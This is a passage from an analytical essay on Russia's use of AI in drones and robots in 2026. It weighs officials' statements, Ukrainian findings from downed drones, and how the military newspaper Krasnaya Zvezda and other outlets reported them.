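Vedomosti's *AI in Russian Drones Is Used for Target Recognition and Navigation* (2026) also reports the uses of AI in drones that Belousov listed in June. These could all be aids for a pilot. Automatic lock-on, for example, keeps a drone following its target despite jamming in the last seconds of flight, but a pilot may still have chosen that target.

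Another deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, went much further on 28 August. According to Sputnik Arabic (2026), he said Russian forces were making wider use of AI drones that could detect and destroy targets independently. Taken literally, that describes an autonomous weapon in use. He may have been speaking loosely about drones that finish an attack after a pilot has picked the target. In any case, the 2019 rule about remote control was written for ground robots.

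Ukrainian evidence supports the literal reading. Sergei Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, has examined data from Russian drones that Ukraine shot down. Most of the data is encrypted, but he found the names of objects the software had learned to recognise, such as tanks, cars and locomotives. He said that Russia's V2U and newer Molniya drones could search for targets on their own, and that a crew could tell a drone to follow a railway until it found a train and then hit the locomotive. He also reported that the V2U's storage had grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, which he took as a sign of larger AI models.

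These remarks reached Russian readers through RT's *Russia Has Long Used Such Technologies* (2026). RT, a state outlet, had reason to publicize a Ukrainian admission of falling behind, and Beskrestnov had reason to stress the danger because he wanted Ukraine to catch up. But the wreckage is physical evidence, and two officials on opposite sides described the same ability within days of each other, so Russia was probably using some autonomous weapons by the late summer of 2026. The data doesn't show how often the software picks the right target, or how often a pilot is watching. The quoted parts of Mordvichev's Krasnaya Zvezda interview a month later cover sensors that work without an operator, but not drones that attack without one.

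Mordvichev told President Putin at the Centre-2026 exercise that the army had already worked out "a whole tactics" for robotic platforms, according to RT's *Mordvichev Reported to Putin on Tactics for Using Robots* (2026). RT's short item doesn't explain the tactics. In 2025, Burenok listed basic work still to be done, such as deciding which tasks to give robots and writing scenarios for their use. He also wrote that nobody had yet used robots as a coordinated group in real, unpredictable combat. The army may have resolved some of these problems during another year of war, but a general's report to the president at a showpiece exercise is weak evidence that it did.

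The wording of Shcherbinin's November interview changed as the story spread. Kommersant published the interview at 13:44 on 24 November, and its accompanying news item described AI for analysing the situation, with some of the *resheniya* already in combat trials. *Resheniya* can mean either "solutions", as in software products, or "decisions". Half an hour later, RIA Novosti's *Defence Ministry on Combat Trials of AI for Decision-Making* (2026) described the AI in those trials as being "for decision-making in battle", which readers could easily take to mean that a machine was making the decisions. At 15:32, the summary from the ministry's television channel, Zvezda, described AI as helping to command troops and to control weapons directly, which also leaves unclear who picks the target.

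### Does the newspaper still announce policy first?

Krasnaya Zvezda was not the first to get the news in these cases, as far as their origins are known. Belousov was talking to war correspondents, Mordvichev to the president and Shcherbinin to a privately owned business daily. RIA Novosti had a headline from Shcherbinin's interview within ten minutes. A newspaper that comes out three times a week can't match that speed in print, and the ministry evidently did not hold the news back for it.

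The newspaper may not have lost much, because even before, it was not reliably the first to publish news about doctrine. It printed Gerasimov's 2019 speech two days after he gave it, and its 2020 article on nuclear deterrence appeared two months after Putin's decree. It still publishes original news about equipment and trials. Other outlets relied on it for their reports on the Omsk robots, Salyukov's plans for the Uran-9 and Mordvichev's new sensors. These few examples can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the leadership makes its broadest claims about AI wherever they will reach the intended audience, and that commanders use the newspaper to tell officers what is coming to their units.

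### Guidance for officers, or publicity?

One argument for taking the newspaper seriously is that it has followed real problems closely, so an officer who read it would have had a fair idea of what the army was trying to fix. Anisimov's remedies in 2018 included secure radio links, navigation without satellites and better optics. In March 2019 Krasnaya Zvezda interviewed Vitaly Lopota of the Era research campus about a quadcopter with artificial vision, built for experiments in flying without satellite signals. A year later another specialist, Vladimir Ivanovsky, told the newspaper about putting radar on drones and ground robots, because cameras can't see through fog or find positions hidden inside buildings. The Omsk report of 2024 was about better radio links and machine vision.

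*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) supports this reading, concluding that Russia took robotic warfare very seriously, had made considerable progress in ten years and could tolerate failures. It acknowledges that some Western observers dismissed Russian robots as a "Potemkin village", a display with nothing behind it. The Uran-9 fits both views, because it failed in Syria and the army went on testing it.

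The articles can be read as publicity because they present weaknesses as the next improvement and leave out the trials that went badly. Lopota's quadcopter and the Omsk upgrade make more sense given that operators in Syria lost control of an armed robot for an hour and a half. Bendett observes that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes promote their products before anyone has proved that they work. The known example of the military discussing failed trials frankly comes from a specialist conference.

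It is harder to tell why the newspaper omits rules on what a machine may decide. Puranen and Kukkola report that the ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. Shoigu's promise of AI-based weapons, the Omsk report and Mordvichev's interview all came later, but what is known of them does not explain what the concept allows a machine to decide. The rules may be secret. Allik and colleagues also found in 2021 that Russian planners had not settled on a particular degree of autonomy and expected autonomy to develop gradually, at a different pace for movement, observation and firing. If that was still true after 2022, the newspaper may have had no general rule on firing to print.
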